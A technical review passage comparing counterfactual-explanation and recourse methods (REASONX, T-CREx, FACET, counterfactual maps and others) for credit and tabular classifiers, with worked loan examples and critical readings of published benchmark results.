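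Published robustness figures should also be treated with some caution. *RecourseBench* (2026) tried to reproduce the results of ROAR, a well-known method for generating counterfactuals that stay valid when the model changes. Only 36 of 72 figures came within 15% of the originals. Validity mostly matched, but the cost of the recommended changes often did not.

A related problem arises when the lender could deploy any of several good models. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests counterfactuals on seven kinds of classifier, including random forests and XGBoost. Its method looks for counterfactuals in areas with many training rows that have the desired label, because the classifiers disagree most where data is sparse. On Adult, its counterfactuals were valid for 90.1% of the classifiers on average, against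 75.2% for the next best method. On COMPAS, the recidivism data, the figure was only 72.9%.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, see a drawback in this strategy. They argue that robust advice necessarily directs people to regions where approved cases dominate the data, and that these regions mostly reflect the majority's behaviour. Applicants from smaller groups then have fewer options and may have to change more. The argument draws on theory and on 7,020 experimental runs over 39 datasets. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may be sparsely represented in historical data and that some legitimate cases are rare.

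Ganesh and colleagues propose that lenders share the burden. When a lender updates its model, it usually has several candidates with nearly the same accuracy, and it could choose one that still approves applicants who follow the advice it has already given. I think this is the fairest arrangement, because applicants cannot influence the update. REASONX could help with the choice if the candidates are trees. A query for rows that the old tree approves and a candidate refuses would return every case where the earlier advice no longer holds, which in the worked example is x2 from 3 to just under 4.

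### Results on five credit and income datasets

State and colleagues tested REASONX on 100 rows from each of five datasets, with trees limited to three questions per path. The surrogates approximated an XGBoost black box. "Answered" is the share of rows for which REASONX found at least one contrastive rule.

| Dataset | Global fidelity | Answered, global | Local fidelity | Answered, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
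| Adult | 0.921 | 93% | 0.946 | 100% |
| South German Credit | 0.767 | 77% | 0.952 | 65% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.983 | 99% | 0.874 | 100% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 0.921 | 92% | 0.994 | 96% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 0.905 | 90% | 0.991 | 80% |

With a global surrogate, the answer rate nearly equals the surrogate's fidelity. Each query includes the label the classifier gave the row, and if the tree gives a different label, no path fits and REASONX returns nothing. Returning nothing is better than explaining a refusal with a tree that would have approved the applicant, but averages over the answered rows then leave out the cases where the surrogate is known to be wrong about the classifier.

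The local results on South German Credit show that a surrogate tree can have high fidelity and still lack a contrast. The local neighbourhood contains 10,000 generated rows that keep the applicant's values in all categorical and ordinal columns. The continuous columns vary by at most one standard deviation, so only three columns in this dataset can change. If changing them never reverses the black box's output, a tree that always predicts the fact has perfect fidelity but no leaf with the foil. State and colleagues attribute the missing answers to neighbourhoods too narrow to cross the decision boundary. They use a simple procedure to generate neighbours and suggest LORE's as a natural replacement.

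The local surrogates also gave shorter distances. On South German Credit, the average L1 distance was 0.121 with local surrogates and 0.655 with global ones. State and colleagues take such differences as a sign that local surrogates find closer contrasts. But the local average leaves out the 35% of rows without a contrast, and the neighbourhood excludes most large changes. In L1, a change of category adds 1 to the distance, as much as moving a number across its entire range.

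A query may return no answer because the user's constraints make the foil impossible, the surrogate misclassifies the row, the required confidence is too high, or the neighbourhood is too narrow. An applicant who sees "no answer" could easily conclude that nothing would secure the loan, even if a different neighbourhood would have revealed an option.

### Distances compared with DiCE

DiCE, a tool by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, generates a chosen number of counterfactual examples without a surrogate tree. It can favour examples that differ from one another, but State and colleagues turned this off to make the comparison with REASONX fairer. They ran both tools on 100 Adult rows, with XGBoost as the black box, and measured the L1 distance from each row to its nearest example.

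| Method | Rows answered | Mean distance, no constraints | Mean distance, race and sex fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE, 2 examples | 100% | 1.036 | 0.727 |
| DiCE, 5 examples | 100% | 0.821 | 0.532 |
| REASONX, depth 3 | 96% | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| REASONX, depth 5 | 96% | 0.047 | 0.047 |

Without constraints, REASONX's examples are more than ten times closer than DiCE's, but DiCE did not search very thoroughly. Its distances fell when race and sex were fixed. Fixing features only removes candidates, so DiCE must have missed nearer examples in the unconstrained test.

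The small distances are also partly due to how the features are scaled. Capital gains in Adult run up to about $100,000, so going from no capital gain to one of $5,119 is a distance of only 0.051, while moving up four levels of education is a distance of 0.267. Few refused applicants would find the capital gain easier to achieve, and State and colleagues warn that the nearest contrast need not be the easiest.

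A bigger gap in the evidence is that neither the paper nor its supplement reports what share of REASONX's nearest examples received the foil from XGBoost. The tool can check each example with a single query, so the whole test would have taken about 100 queries. Without the result, the distances are hard to interpret, because an example that stops short of the black box's boundary is closer to the original instance than a valid one. The surrogate's fidelity of 0.921 at depth 3 does not show that the examples are valid, since LORE produced many invalid examples from trees with even higher fidelity. Kostrzewa and Zięba found a similar problem with a version of ROAR that relies on a local LIME surrogate. On a wine dataset, only 72.8% of its counterfactuals were valid even for the original network.

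Deeper trees don't necessarily help the user. Increasing the depth from 3 to 5 raised the surrogate's fidelity from 0.921 to 0.948, but also the average number of contrastive rules per row from 4.3 to 14.4. An applicant given 14 rules would need the constraints or the distance to choose among them.

### Precision and coverage compared with Anchors

State and colleagues compared REASONX's factual rules with those of Anchors, again on 100 rows of the Adult dataset with XGBoost as the black box. Both tools let the user request a minimum precision, which REASONX treats as a minimum confidence.

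| Method and requested precision | Rows answered | Precision | Coverage | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors, 0.80 | 100% | 0.887 | 0.234 | 1.62 |
| Anchors, 0.95 | 100% | 0.930 | 0.174 | 2.66 |
| REASONX (depth 3), 0.80 | 81% | 0.964 | 0.607 | 2.98 |
| REASONX (depth 3), 0.95 | 70% | 0.979 | 0.694 | 2.97 |
| REASONX (depth 5), 0.95 | 76% | 0.988 | 0.602 | 4.00 |

Stricter requirements made Anchors' rules narrower but raised REASONX's average coverage, even though its individual rules did not become broader. Its surrogate tree is fixed, so a higher threshold only removes the leaves that fall below it. The rows in those leaves no longer get an answer and drop out of the average, and the remaining rows tend to be in large, confident leaves.

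REASONX would keep its advantage in coverage even if every unanswered row counted as zero. At depth 3 with a threshold of 0.95, it would still average 0.49, nearly three times Anchors' 0.174. Its advantage in precision is less secure. If REASONX had answered the remaining 30% of rows with an average precision below about 0.82, its overall average would have fallen below Anchors' 0.930. Lower precision is quite possible on those rows, because the surrogate either disagreed with the black box or was not confident enough.

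The two tools also measure coverage differently. State and colleagues took the figures for Anchors from its own software, which uses altered rows, while REASONX computes coverage from counts stored in the tree. Neither set of figures shows whether the rules help answer "why not?", because a factual rule explains only the output the applicant already has.

Excluding initialisation, REASONX took about 0.01 seconds per factual rule, compared with 0.3 seconds for Anchors. Anchors queries the black box anew for each explanation, whereas REASONX looks up a path in a tree that is already built.

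### Limits of the tool and the tests

No users have tested REASONX. State and colleagues call for studies of how experts and lay people perceive it, how easily they can express what they know as constraints, and whether they trust its answers too readily. Their credit cases are constructed examples, and they do not claim that REASONX outperforms methods specialised for a single task.

REASONX currently handles only tabular data and two labels. Every condition must be linear, so a user can require debt to be at most a third of income but cannot limit the product of two columns whose values can both change. Running time grows quickly with the depth of the tree, and REASONX recomputes each revised query from scratch, which could make a long session slow.

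REASONX has no natural-language layer, although the loan dialogue suggests that an applicant can simply ask it a question. Its intended user is currently a developer who writes the constraints in Python. An applicant would have to tell that developer which changes are possible, and the quality of the answer would depend on how well the developer translated them into constraints.

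## T-CREx: contrastive rules for whole groups

REASONX can answer for a group of applicants if the user describes the group, whereas T-CREx (Trees for Counterfactual Rule Explanation) finds the groups itself. Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan describe it in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*. T-CREx produces a small set of contrastive rules, along with metarules that divide the applicants into groups and give each group one of the rules.

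### Which rules T-CREx keeps

T-CREx takes a table of real rows, gets the black box's output for each, and trains a surrogate on them. The surrogate can be a random forest, but a single decision tree is the usual choice. Every node of the tree is a candidate rule, including those in the middle, because the splits above a node define a box of rows. A tree with L leaves therefore yields 2L − 1 candidates. For a candidate R and a black box f,

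coverage(R) = share of real rows that fall inside R

accuracy(R) = share of the rows inside R to which f gives the foil

A candidate rule qualifies if its coverage (which the paper calls "feasibility") is at least ρ and its accuracy is at least τ. The user sets both thresholds. T-CREx then discards any qualifying rule that lies inside a larger one.

T-CREx uses the surrogate only to find candidate boundaries. It then calculates the accuracy of each box from the black-box model's outputs, not the surrogate's labels. But this accuracy is an average over the whole box. The first section's rule with an income split at 38 would pass at τ = 0.9, and the one with a split at 39.9 would pass even at τ = 0.99, although the nearest counterfactual example fails in both cases.

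### Two groups of applicants

Suppose the two-column lender opens a second route. It still approves incomes of at least 40 with debts of at most 15, and it now also approves anyone with an income of at least 52, whatever the debt. Incomes again run evenly from 20 to 60 and debts from 0 to 30. A standard tree splits on income at 40, then splits the higher incomes on debt at 15, then splits those with larger debts on income at 52. With τ = 0.9, two of its seven nodes survive as rules:

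- Rule A: income at least 40 and debt at most 15 (coverage 25%)
- Rule B: income at least 52 and debt above 15 (coverage 10%)

T-CREx assigns each applicant x the rule with the lowest cost:

cost(x, R) = number of columns x must change to enter R − coverage(R)

Coverage never exceeds 1, so it matters only when two rules require the same number of changes.

| Refused applicants | Example (income, debt) | Cost of rule A | Cost of rule B | Advice |
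|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 40, debt at most 15 | (35, 10) | 0.75 | 1.90 | Raise income to 40 |
| Income below 40, debt above 15 | (35, 20) | 1.75 | 0.90 | Raise income to 52 |
| Income from 40 to 52, debt above 15 | (45, 20) | 0.75 | 0.90 | Cut debt to 15 |

To find these groups, T-CREx cuts the table at every threshold in the surviving rules, which here gives six cells. All rows in a cell fail the same conditions, so they have the same costs, and T-CREx needs to test only one point per cell. A second decision tree then merges neighbouring cells that share a rule into larger boxes, which are the metarules. To explain the decision for a new applicant, T-CREx only has to look up the box that contains them.

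The first two groups have the same incomes but face different thresholds. A counterfactual example of (40, 10) for the first applicant would not reveal this, nor would (52, 20) for the second. The metarules also show when the advice would change. If an applicant at (35, 14) borrows another 2 thousand, they move into the second group, and the income they are advised to reach rises from 40 to 52.

The choice of τ can remove the distinction. At τ = 0.7, the node "income at least 40" qualifies and replaces both rules. All applicants with incomes below 40 would then get the same advice, although it often fails for those with larger debts. Applicants like (45, 20) would already satisfy the only rule.

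Like LORE, T-CREx ignores the size of a change in its cost function. An applicant at (39, 16) would be told they need 13 thousand more in income, although one thousand more in income and one thousand less in debt would be enough. Bewley and colleagues left distance out deliberately, because if the cost varied continuously, no single rule would be guaranteed to be best for a sizeable group.

Rule B also requires debt to stay above 15, although the lender has no such requirement. The rules kept from a single tree cannot overlap, so this condition only separates B from A. An applicant could reasonably read it, however, as a warning against paying off debt.

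### Groups in real data

On the Adult census table, T-CREx found two rules and five metarules for predicting high income. Bewley and colleagues describe an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week. For a high-income prediction, the rule requires this person to be married and have at least a bachelor's degree, while staying between 40 and 51 years old and working no more than 40 hours. At 55, the same person would also have to work at least 41 hours. A counterfactual example for one person could not show that this extra requirement depends on age.

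A second case concerns 23 people whom a model had classified as diabetic. T-CREx gave twelve of them the rule "glucose at most 139.5 and age at most 30.5". Seven of the twelve were over 30, and six of those seven already met the glucose limit, so the only change the rule required of them was a lower age. Patients cannot act on that, but an auditor would want to know that the model relies so heavily on age. The current implementation cannot exclude such changes, whereas REASONX and LOREsa both accept constraints.

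### The original evaluation

Bewley and colleagues tested T-CREx on nine tabular datasets with binary labels, among them Adult, COMPAS, credit card defaults and HELOC (home equity credit lines), using ten-fold cross-validation. The black box was an XGBoost model with 50 small trees. They fixed ρ at 0.02 and ran T-CREx with τ at 0.9 and at 0.99.

The baselines were LORE, RF-OCSE (which extracts counterfactual rules from random forests) and AReS. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced AReS to summarise the recourse options for a whole population, so that people could check a model for discrimination before deploying it. Like T-CREx, AReS describes subgroups and gives them rules, but it sorts numerical values into preset bins, while T-CREx takes its thresholds from the tree.

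T-CREx's rules were the most accurate on eight of the nine datasets with τ at 0.99, and AReS's were slightly more accurate on the ninth. With τ at 0.9, T-CREx's rules had the highest coverage on all nine and the fewest conditions on seven. Each variant processed every test row in every fold of every dataset in under five seconds, while AReS averaged over 50 seconds for a single HELOC row.

Some of this advantage comes from how the comparison was set up. T-CREx's objective includes coverage. LORE can return several rules, but the comparison kept only the one with the fewest conditions. RF-OCSE is designed to work directly on a random forest, but here it was applied to a surrogate forest.

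Bewley and colleagues also measured the distance from each row to the nearest point of its rule. T-CREx gave shorter distances than AReS and LORE on seven datasets, though RF-OCSE usually gave the shortest. The researchers did not report how often the black box classifies that nearest point as the foil. Their accuracy score describes test rows already inside a rule, and most of those are not at its edge, where the nearest point lies.

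### A less favourable benchmark

In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets, using the same preprocessing and five-fold splits for every method. For classification, the black-box models were a logistic regression and a neural network.

T-CREx's direct competitor was *GLANCE* (2024), by Kavouras and colleagues. It looks for actions (specific changes to columns) that many applicants can share. The implementation documented in humancompatible.explain's *GLANCE* starts by default with 100 clusters of rows and merges them until ten remain. An action that suits a whole cluster must usually be large enough for the members furthest from approval, whereas a rule such as "income at least 40" lets each applicant raise their income only as much as necessary.

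Furman and colleagues found that T-CREx had a very low success rate, but that the counterfactuals it did produce were closer and more plausible than GLANCE's. Their main text shows these results as box plots, without numbers for each dataset. An earlier study involving two of the same researchers, *Unifying Perspectives* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024), gives per-dataset numbers for six datasets that are also in CEL, with the same two kinds of black box.

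| Dataset | T-CREx validity, neural network | T-CREx validity, logistic regression | GLANCE validity, neural network | GLANCE validity, logistic regression | T-CREx distance, neural network | GLANCE distance, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Digits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 2.01 |
| HELOC | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
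| Law | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Moons | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Wine | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.70 |

Averaged over all twelve combinations, validity is 0.90 for T-CREx and 0.91 for GLANCE, well above the very low rates that CEL reports. Only Law with logistic regression looks like a failure.

However, the distances make the T-CREx figures hard to believe. On Blobs, an artificial table of separate clusters, every altered row supposedly received the foil after moving a distance of 0.00. The method of Wachter and colleagues, which searches for the smallest change, had to move rows by 0.23 on Blobs and 2.10 on Digits. Most likely, many of T-CREx's rows had hardly moved and the evaluation wrongly counted them as successes. If CEL later stopped counting such rows, T-CREx's success rate would have dropped without any change in the method.

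### What could explain the gap

The evidence is mixed on whether the black box is the cause. It could be, because XGBoost's boundaries consist of single-column thresholds, which boxes fit well, while a logistic regression's boundary is diagonal. Bewley and colleagues repeated their Adult test with a neural network and got broadly similar scores. In the table above, T-CREx did much worse with logistic regression on Law, but better on HELOC and Moons. Its Law figures also varied widely between folds, with a standard deviation of 0.29 for both black boxes.

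Setting τ too low or too high could lower the success rate, because a low value admits rules with more refusals inside them and a high value may leave no qualifying rule. The latter happened on three of the nine original datasets at some settings. T-CREx also fails if its grid exceeds 100,000 cells. CEL's main text does not state its values of ρ and τ. The software's page, PyPI's *CEL*, lists validity separately from coverage, which here means the share of rows that get a counterfactual. Wielopolski and colleagues report a T-CREx coverage of 1.00 throughout, so a lack of rules was not the problem in their study.

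Their six datasets also contain only numbers, whereas CEL adds tables such as Adult that mix numbers with categories. T-CREx needs special handling for categories, and an implementation that treated category codes as ordinary numbers could produce rows that make no sense. CEL's description is too brief to show whether its implementation did this.

Surrogate error in the usual sense explains little, because T-CREx checks each rule against the black box's outputs. The remaining errors can still occur at the points applicants would move to in order to satisfy a rule. Suppose a black box approves a row if two columns, each between 0 and 1, sum to at least 1. With evenly spread rows, the rule "both columns at least 0.356" has an accuracy of 90%. For anyone below 0.356 on both columns, the nearest point that satisfies the rule is its corner, where the columns sum to only 0.712, so the black box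 would reject anyone who moved there. A rule with an accuracy of 99% would have its corner at 0.462, where the sum is 0.924, which is still too low for approval.

A rule can therefore score 99% in the original evaluation and 0% in a benchmark that moves each applicant to the nearest point. This difference in measurement is enough to produce a large gap, whatever the settings. Someone could check this by taking the rules from the original experiments, moving each test row to the nearest point of its rule, and running the black box on the results. Moving the points a little further inside the rules would then show how much extra distance is needed for a reliable answer.

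### Why rankings depend on the metric

No method in CEL scored best on every measure. Among those that explain single rows, CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals, DiCE changed the fewest columns, and PPCEF and CCHVAE had near-perfect validity and high plausibility. CCHVAE took about 12 seconds on average, and CEGP took 474.

These goals conflict even for the simple lender. The nearest approved row to (35, 10) under the original policy is (40, 10). If most approved applicants earn more than 50, (52, 10) will score higher on plausibility, so no single row is best on both measures. Including invalid counterfactuals in the average distance also makes methods that stop short of the boundary look better than they are. REASONX's figures may have this problem too.

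Two measures of the same property can also disagree. On Blobs with a neural network, Wielopolski and colleagues measured plausibility with an anomaly detector and with the log density of the target class, where higher is better on both. T-CREx scored better than GLANCE on the first (0.02 against −0.10) but worse on the second (−44.51 against −7.16). This could happen if T-CREx had barely moved the rows and the detector had learned from all the classes, because the rows would look like ordinary data but unlikely members of the target class.

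AReS, as Bewley and colleagues describe it, writes separate rules for subgroups. Yet CEL attributes AReS's low validity on Adult (0.17) to the search for one change that suits the entire population, and contrasts this with methods that work on subgroups. The low score may reflect how CEL turned the rules into altered rows more than the value of dividing people into groups.

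## FACET and counterfactual maps: regions computed without a surrogate

T-CREx checks its rules against the black box only on average, so a rule that is 99% accurate can still be wrong in the part of its region that an applicant would move into. For a tree ensemble, an explainer with access to the model's structure can avoid this error. Each tree divides the feature space into boxes and gives every row in a box the same score. The ensemble's output is therefore constant wherever one box from each tree overlaps, and an explanation that describes such an overlap is true of every row in it.

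### Two trees and their overlaps

Suppose a lender's classifier has two trees. Each gives an application a score, and the lender approves if the average is at least 0.5. Incomes again run from 20 to 60 and debts from 0 to 30, both in thousands.

- Tree 1 gives 0.2 if income is below 40. For higher incomes, it gives 0.8 if debt is at most 15 and 0.4 if not.
- Tree 2 gives 0.7 if income is at least 52. For lower incomes, it gives 0.6 if debt is at most 12 and 0.1 if not.

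Three leaves in each tree make nine pairs. Two are contradictory (for example, no income is both below 40 and at least 52), which leaves seven boxes.

| Income | Debt | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | At most 12 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | refused |
| Below 40 | Above 12 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | refused |
| 40 to 52 | At most 12 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | approved (box A) |
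| 40 to 52 | 12 to 15 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | refused |
| 40 to 52 | Above 15 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | refused |
| At least 52 | At most 15 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | approved (box B) |
| At least 52 | Above 15 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | approved (box C) |

Neither tree contains this policy on its own. Tree 1 gives an applicant at (45, 14) a score of 0.8, but the ensemble refuses.

Listing every overlap soon becomes impossible. A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has 32¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Most are contradictory, but the number that remain can grow exponentially with tree depth. A practical method has to generate only some of the boxes or merge them.

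### FACET: a searchable stock of regions

*FACET* (VanNostrand, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computes many approved boxes, called counterfactual regions, in advance and lets people search them. The easiest way to find one is to follow an approved row through every tree. For example, a row at (45, 8) ends in the 0.8 leaf of tree 1 and the 0.6 leaf of tree 2, and the overlap of those leaves is box A. FACET favours large regions with realistic combinations of values.

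*Counterfactual Explanation Analytics* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the index that makes the search fast. The index draws grid lines across each column and stores two bit strings for each line, with one bit per region. The first string marks the regions whose upper edge is above the line, and the second marks those whose lower edge is below it. Suppose one line is at an income of 45, another is at a debt of 13, and the regions are in the order A, B, C. The string for "starts below an income of 45" is 100, and the string for "starts below a debt of 13" is 110. For an applicant at (35, 10), FACET combines the two strings with AND, gets 100, and loads only region A. If no region in the applicant's grid cell is suitable, FACET searches neighbouring cells.

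The user's preferences become clauses of a query, much as in SQL. Here is what four of them would do for a refused applicant at (35, 14), whose nearest region is box A.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave debt unchanged | Only box B remains, since A needs less debt and C needs more |
| Consider only incomes up to 50 | Only box A remains, cut down to incomes from 40 to 50 |
| Require an income range at least 10 wide | Only box A remains, because B and C are 8 wide |
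| Count a change in debt as five times as costly | Box B moves ahead of box A |

The last row divides each change by its column's range, as before. The total is then 5/40 + 5 × 2/30, or about 0.46, for box A and 17/40, or about 0.43, for box B.

Applicants can make these queries through a loan dashboard built for the demonstration instead of writing them. They drag sliders to set ranges, click a lock to fix a column, and reorder the columns to show which they would rather change. They can also save a scenario and compare it with others. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested whether lay people understand regions better than single points.

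In one result on the dashboard, an applicant whose co-applicant income is $0 needs a co-applicant income of $1,752 to $2,322. The upper figure is easy to misread because it marks only the end of the region FACET chose, and the classifier may well approve higher values. In the two-tree example, box A ends at an income of 52 only because box B starts there. A display could join neighbouring boxes like these, or at least label the upper edge as the end of the guarantee.

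### Room for small errors

A counterfactual example gives the applicant exact values to reach, and people often miss them. The nearest approved point to (35, 14) is (40, 12), the corner of box A. If the applicant's final income and debt are each slightly off, with errors equally likely in both directions, the lender approves one time in four.

An applicant at the centre of box A, (46, 6), stays in the box despite any error smaller than 6 in either column. VanNostrand and colleagues call this property robustness, and formally define a region as a ball around a point, inside which every row receives the foil. FACET stores and displays boxes, though, and an applicant who does just enough to enter a box is at its edge, with no margin for error. Gaining the full margin requires larger changes, since reaching the centre takes 11 more in income and 8 less in debt, whereas reaching the corner takes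 5 more and 2 less. A lender could instead advise (41, 11), which allows for errors of up to 1.

This protects against errors in the applicant's values but not against retraining, which can move all the edges of a region, however wide it is. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) raise the problem of retraining in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*.

### FACET's results and their reproduction

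On eight public datasets, *FACET* reports generating explanations similar in quality to those of leading methods in about a tenth of the time. Three outside reviewers later reran the experiments on their own machines and got nearly identical figures (VanNostrand, Kanellis and colleagues, 2024, *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2024 Paper*). They found one small discrepancy, in the maximum tree depth, and FACET's developers updated the script to run both settings.

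FACET's first author is also an author of the report, and the reviewers ran the developers' scripts. This is good evidence that the code produces the published results, but it could not show whether the comparison was demanding. The main comparison used forests of only 10 trees with a maximum depth of five. The report also claims more than the original abstract, stating that FACET beats existing methods on quality as well as speed. FACET can't beat them on every measure, because one of them, OCEAN, solves an optimisation problem for each row and returns the nearest possible counterfactual, so no method can beat it on the distance it minimises.

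The robustness test moved each method's nearest explanation by random amounts and counted how many stayed valid. Methods that minimise distance are bound to do badly on this test because their answers lie on the boundary. Moving those answers slightly inside the boundary first would have made the comparison fairer and taken little extra computation.

### Counterfactual maps: proving that a region is the nearest

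Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, first released in February, find the nearest region and prove that nothing is closer. They start by converting the ensemble into a single tree with exactly the same outputs, using an earlier technique called born-again trees. In the two-tree example, the seven boxes shrink to four:

- income at least 52: approved
- income from 40 to 52, debt at most 12: approved
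- income from 40 to 52, debt above 12: refused
- income below 40: refused

Unlike a typical surrogate, this tree matches the ensemble's prediction on every possible row by construction. If the tree were small enough, REASONX could query it, and the answers would hold for the ensemble itself.

Next, the method sorts the boxes for each label into a KD-tree, a hierarchy in which each node stores one large box enclosing all the boxes below it. The distance from a row x to a box with edges a and b is easy to compute. On each column it is

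max(0, a − x, x − b)

and the L1 distance is the sum over the columns. For the applicant at (35, 14), the approved box with incomes from 40 to 52 is at a distance of 5/40 + 2/30, or 0.192, and the one with incomes from 52 is at 17/40, or 0.425. Now suppose that a thousand small approved boxes lay above an income of 52 instead of one. The large box enclosing them would still be 0.425 away, and everything inside it must be at least that far. Having found a box at 0.192, the search can dismiss all thousand with one comparison. It stops once no unopened node could contain anything closer, and that is the certificate of optimality.

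The map assigns every possible applicant to a nearest approved box. In this example, applicants with incomes below 40 who owe less than 21 should aim for an income of 40 and a debt of at most 12. Those who owe more should aim for an income of 52. T-CREx's metarules divide applicants in a similar way, but by counting columns instead of measuring distances.

A later version of the paper includes forests of 1,000 trees of depth 10. Its exact method must finish the conversion before it can answer anything, while a budgeted variant stops early.

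| Dataset | Columns | Exact preprocessing | Exact query | Budgeted preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6, binary or categorical | 1.6 s | 1.0 ms | 2.3 s |
| FICO (credit) | 10, binary or categorical | 10.6 s | 7.4 ms | 42.7 s |
| Seeds | 7, numerical | 322 s | 9.2 ms | 21.7 s |
| Pima diabetes | 8, numerical | 2,199 s | 13.2 ms | 303 s |
| Breast cancer | 9, ordinal | 6,633 s | 34.4 ms | 180 s |

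Queries are always fast, but preprocessing takes from under two seconds to nearly two hours. The kind of column matters more than the number of rows or trees. A yes-or-no column has only one threshold, but a numerical column can have a different one at every split, and the numbers of thresholds multiply across columns. Memory use follows the same pattern. With 100 trees of depth 5, the index took about 3.2 GB for Pima and 23 KB for COMPAS.

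The credit data in these tests had no numerical columns, and no table had more than nine numerical or ordinal ones. A lender's table might have 30, including incomes, balances and payment histories, and these results give little reason to expect the exact method to handle that many. Khouna and colleagues identify the conversion as the main bottleneck.

For the cases the map can handle, preprocessing soon saves more time than it takes. In the February version, OCEAN took about three and a half hours to explain 1,000 Pima rows with a forest of 100 trees of depth 5. The map took just over four minutes, nearly all of it for preprocessing, and its total time was lower than OCEAN's after fewer than 20 rows. A lender that needs only an occasional explanation may still prefer OCEAN.

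### Stopping early with a known error

The budgeted variant labels large boxes without fully splitting them. For each box, it finds the least favourable leaf that any row in the box could reach in each tree, then averages those leaves' scores. For the box "income at least 52", the worst scores are 0.4 from tree 1 and 0.7 from tree 2. They average 0.55, so every row in the box is approved and the method doesn't need to split it by debt. For "income at least 40", the worst scores average only 0.25, which is too low to guarantee approval, so the method splits the box and repeats the check on the smaller boxes.

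When the method reaches its budget of labelled boxes, some of the table remains unresolved. Let U be the distance from the applicant to the nearest box known to have the foil, and L the distance to the nearest unresolved box. If U is no greater than L, the known box is certainly the nearest one with the foil. Otherwise, it is at most U − L farther from the applicant than the nearest one.

For the largest Pima forest, no answers were certified with a budget of 10,000 boxes, and the counterfactuals were 1.74 times as far away as necessary. With 100,000 boxes, 44% of the answers were certified. With a million, every answer was certified in every configuration tested, although Khouna and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed for other forests.

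Two counterfactuals can both be certified as being at the minimum distance and still change different columns. For one breast-cancer row, OCEAN and the map both found counterfactuals at the minimum distance of 8, but OCEAN changed five columns and the map changed four. Feature Tweaking, a popular heuristic, proposed a single change at a distance of 5, but it did not change the forest's output.

### Which columns can change the output

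FACET and counterfactual maps return values for the columns. A separate line of research asks only which columns are responsible, and defines the answer in logic. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, use two definitions:

- A "why" explanation is a minimal set of columns whose current values guarantee the output, whatever the other columns hold.
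- A "why not" explanation is a minimal set of columns that could change the output if they took other values while the rest stayed the same.

"Minimal" means that no smaller subset would be enough. Their example is a tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an article from four columns: author (known or unknown), thread (new or follow-up), length (long or short), and the person's location (home or work). The tree predicts "skips" for all long texts. For short texts, it predicts "reads" if the thread is new or the author is known, and "skips" if the text is a follow-up by an unknown author.

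For a short text by a known author in a new thread, read at work, the prediction is "reads". Making the text long reverses the prediction, so {length} is a "why not" explanation. Changing only the thread or only the author has no effect, because a short text is still predicted as "reads" if the author is known or the thread is new. Changing both reverses the prediction, so {thread, author} is another explanation. The place of reading never affects the prediction.

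The "why" explanations can be derived from these sets. Each must contain at least one column from every "why not" explanation. If one shared no column with {thread, author}, changing those two columns could reverse the output while the supposedly sufficient columns stayed fixed, which is a contradiction. The minimal sets that meet this condition are called minimal hitting sets, and here they are {length, thread} and {length, author}. The relation also works in reverse, so a program that has found all the explanations of one kind can derive those of the other.

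Ignatiev and colleagues state that {length, thread} is the only "why" explanation for this article, but their own theorem contradicts this, because short texts by known authors are read whether the thread is new or a follow-up.

For the two-tree lender, the applicant at (45, 14) has two "why not" explanations, {income} and {debt}, and one "why" explanation, {income, debt}. The sets are exact, but they omit the size of the change needed, which is either 7 more in income or 2 less in debt. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) adds ranges to "why" explanations and looks for the most general one. For an applicant with an income of 35, this would turn "income is 35" into "income is below 40". Anchors could return the same condition, but with an estimated precision instead of a proof.

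In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) explain both outputs in one answer. Given two cases with different outputs, they look for a condition specific to each and a context that both share. They prefer the shortest answer overall and, among equally short answers, the one with the longest shared context. For example, the original lender's policy refuses an applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 10, but approves one with an income of 45 and the same debt. The answer is that the first has an income below 40, the second has an income of at least 40, and both have a debt of at most 15. A foil tree could omit the debt condition.

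Geibinger and colleagues prove that in propositional logic this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class thought to be harder than the problems a SAT solver normally handles. Even checking one proposed explanation means ruling out every possible counterexample, and finding the shortest explanation requires a further search. They built a prototype and ran three case studies, which is far from explaining a forest of 1,000 trees.

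### What the guarantee covers

These methods require access to the model's internals. A lender has that access, but an applicant, or an auditor who can only submit rows, usually does not. The geometric methods also need a model whose output is constant within box-shaped regions. A logistic regression or a neural network has sloping or curved boundaries, so explaining one exactly requires other techniques. It is often more practical to use a surrogate for these models and check its proposed explanations against the original model. A surrogate is harder to justify for a tree ensemble that the lender can inspect, unless the exact computation is too slow.

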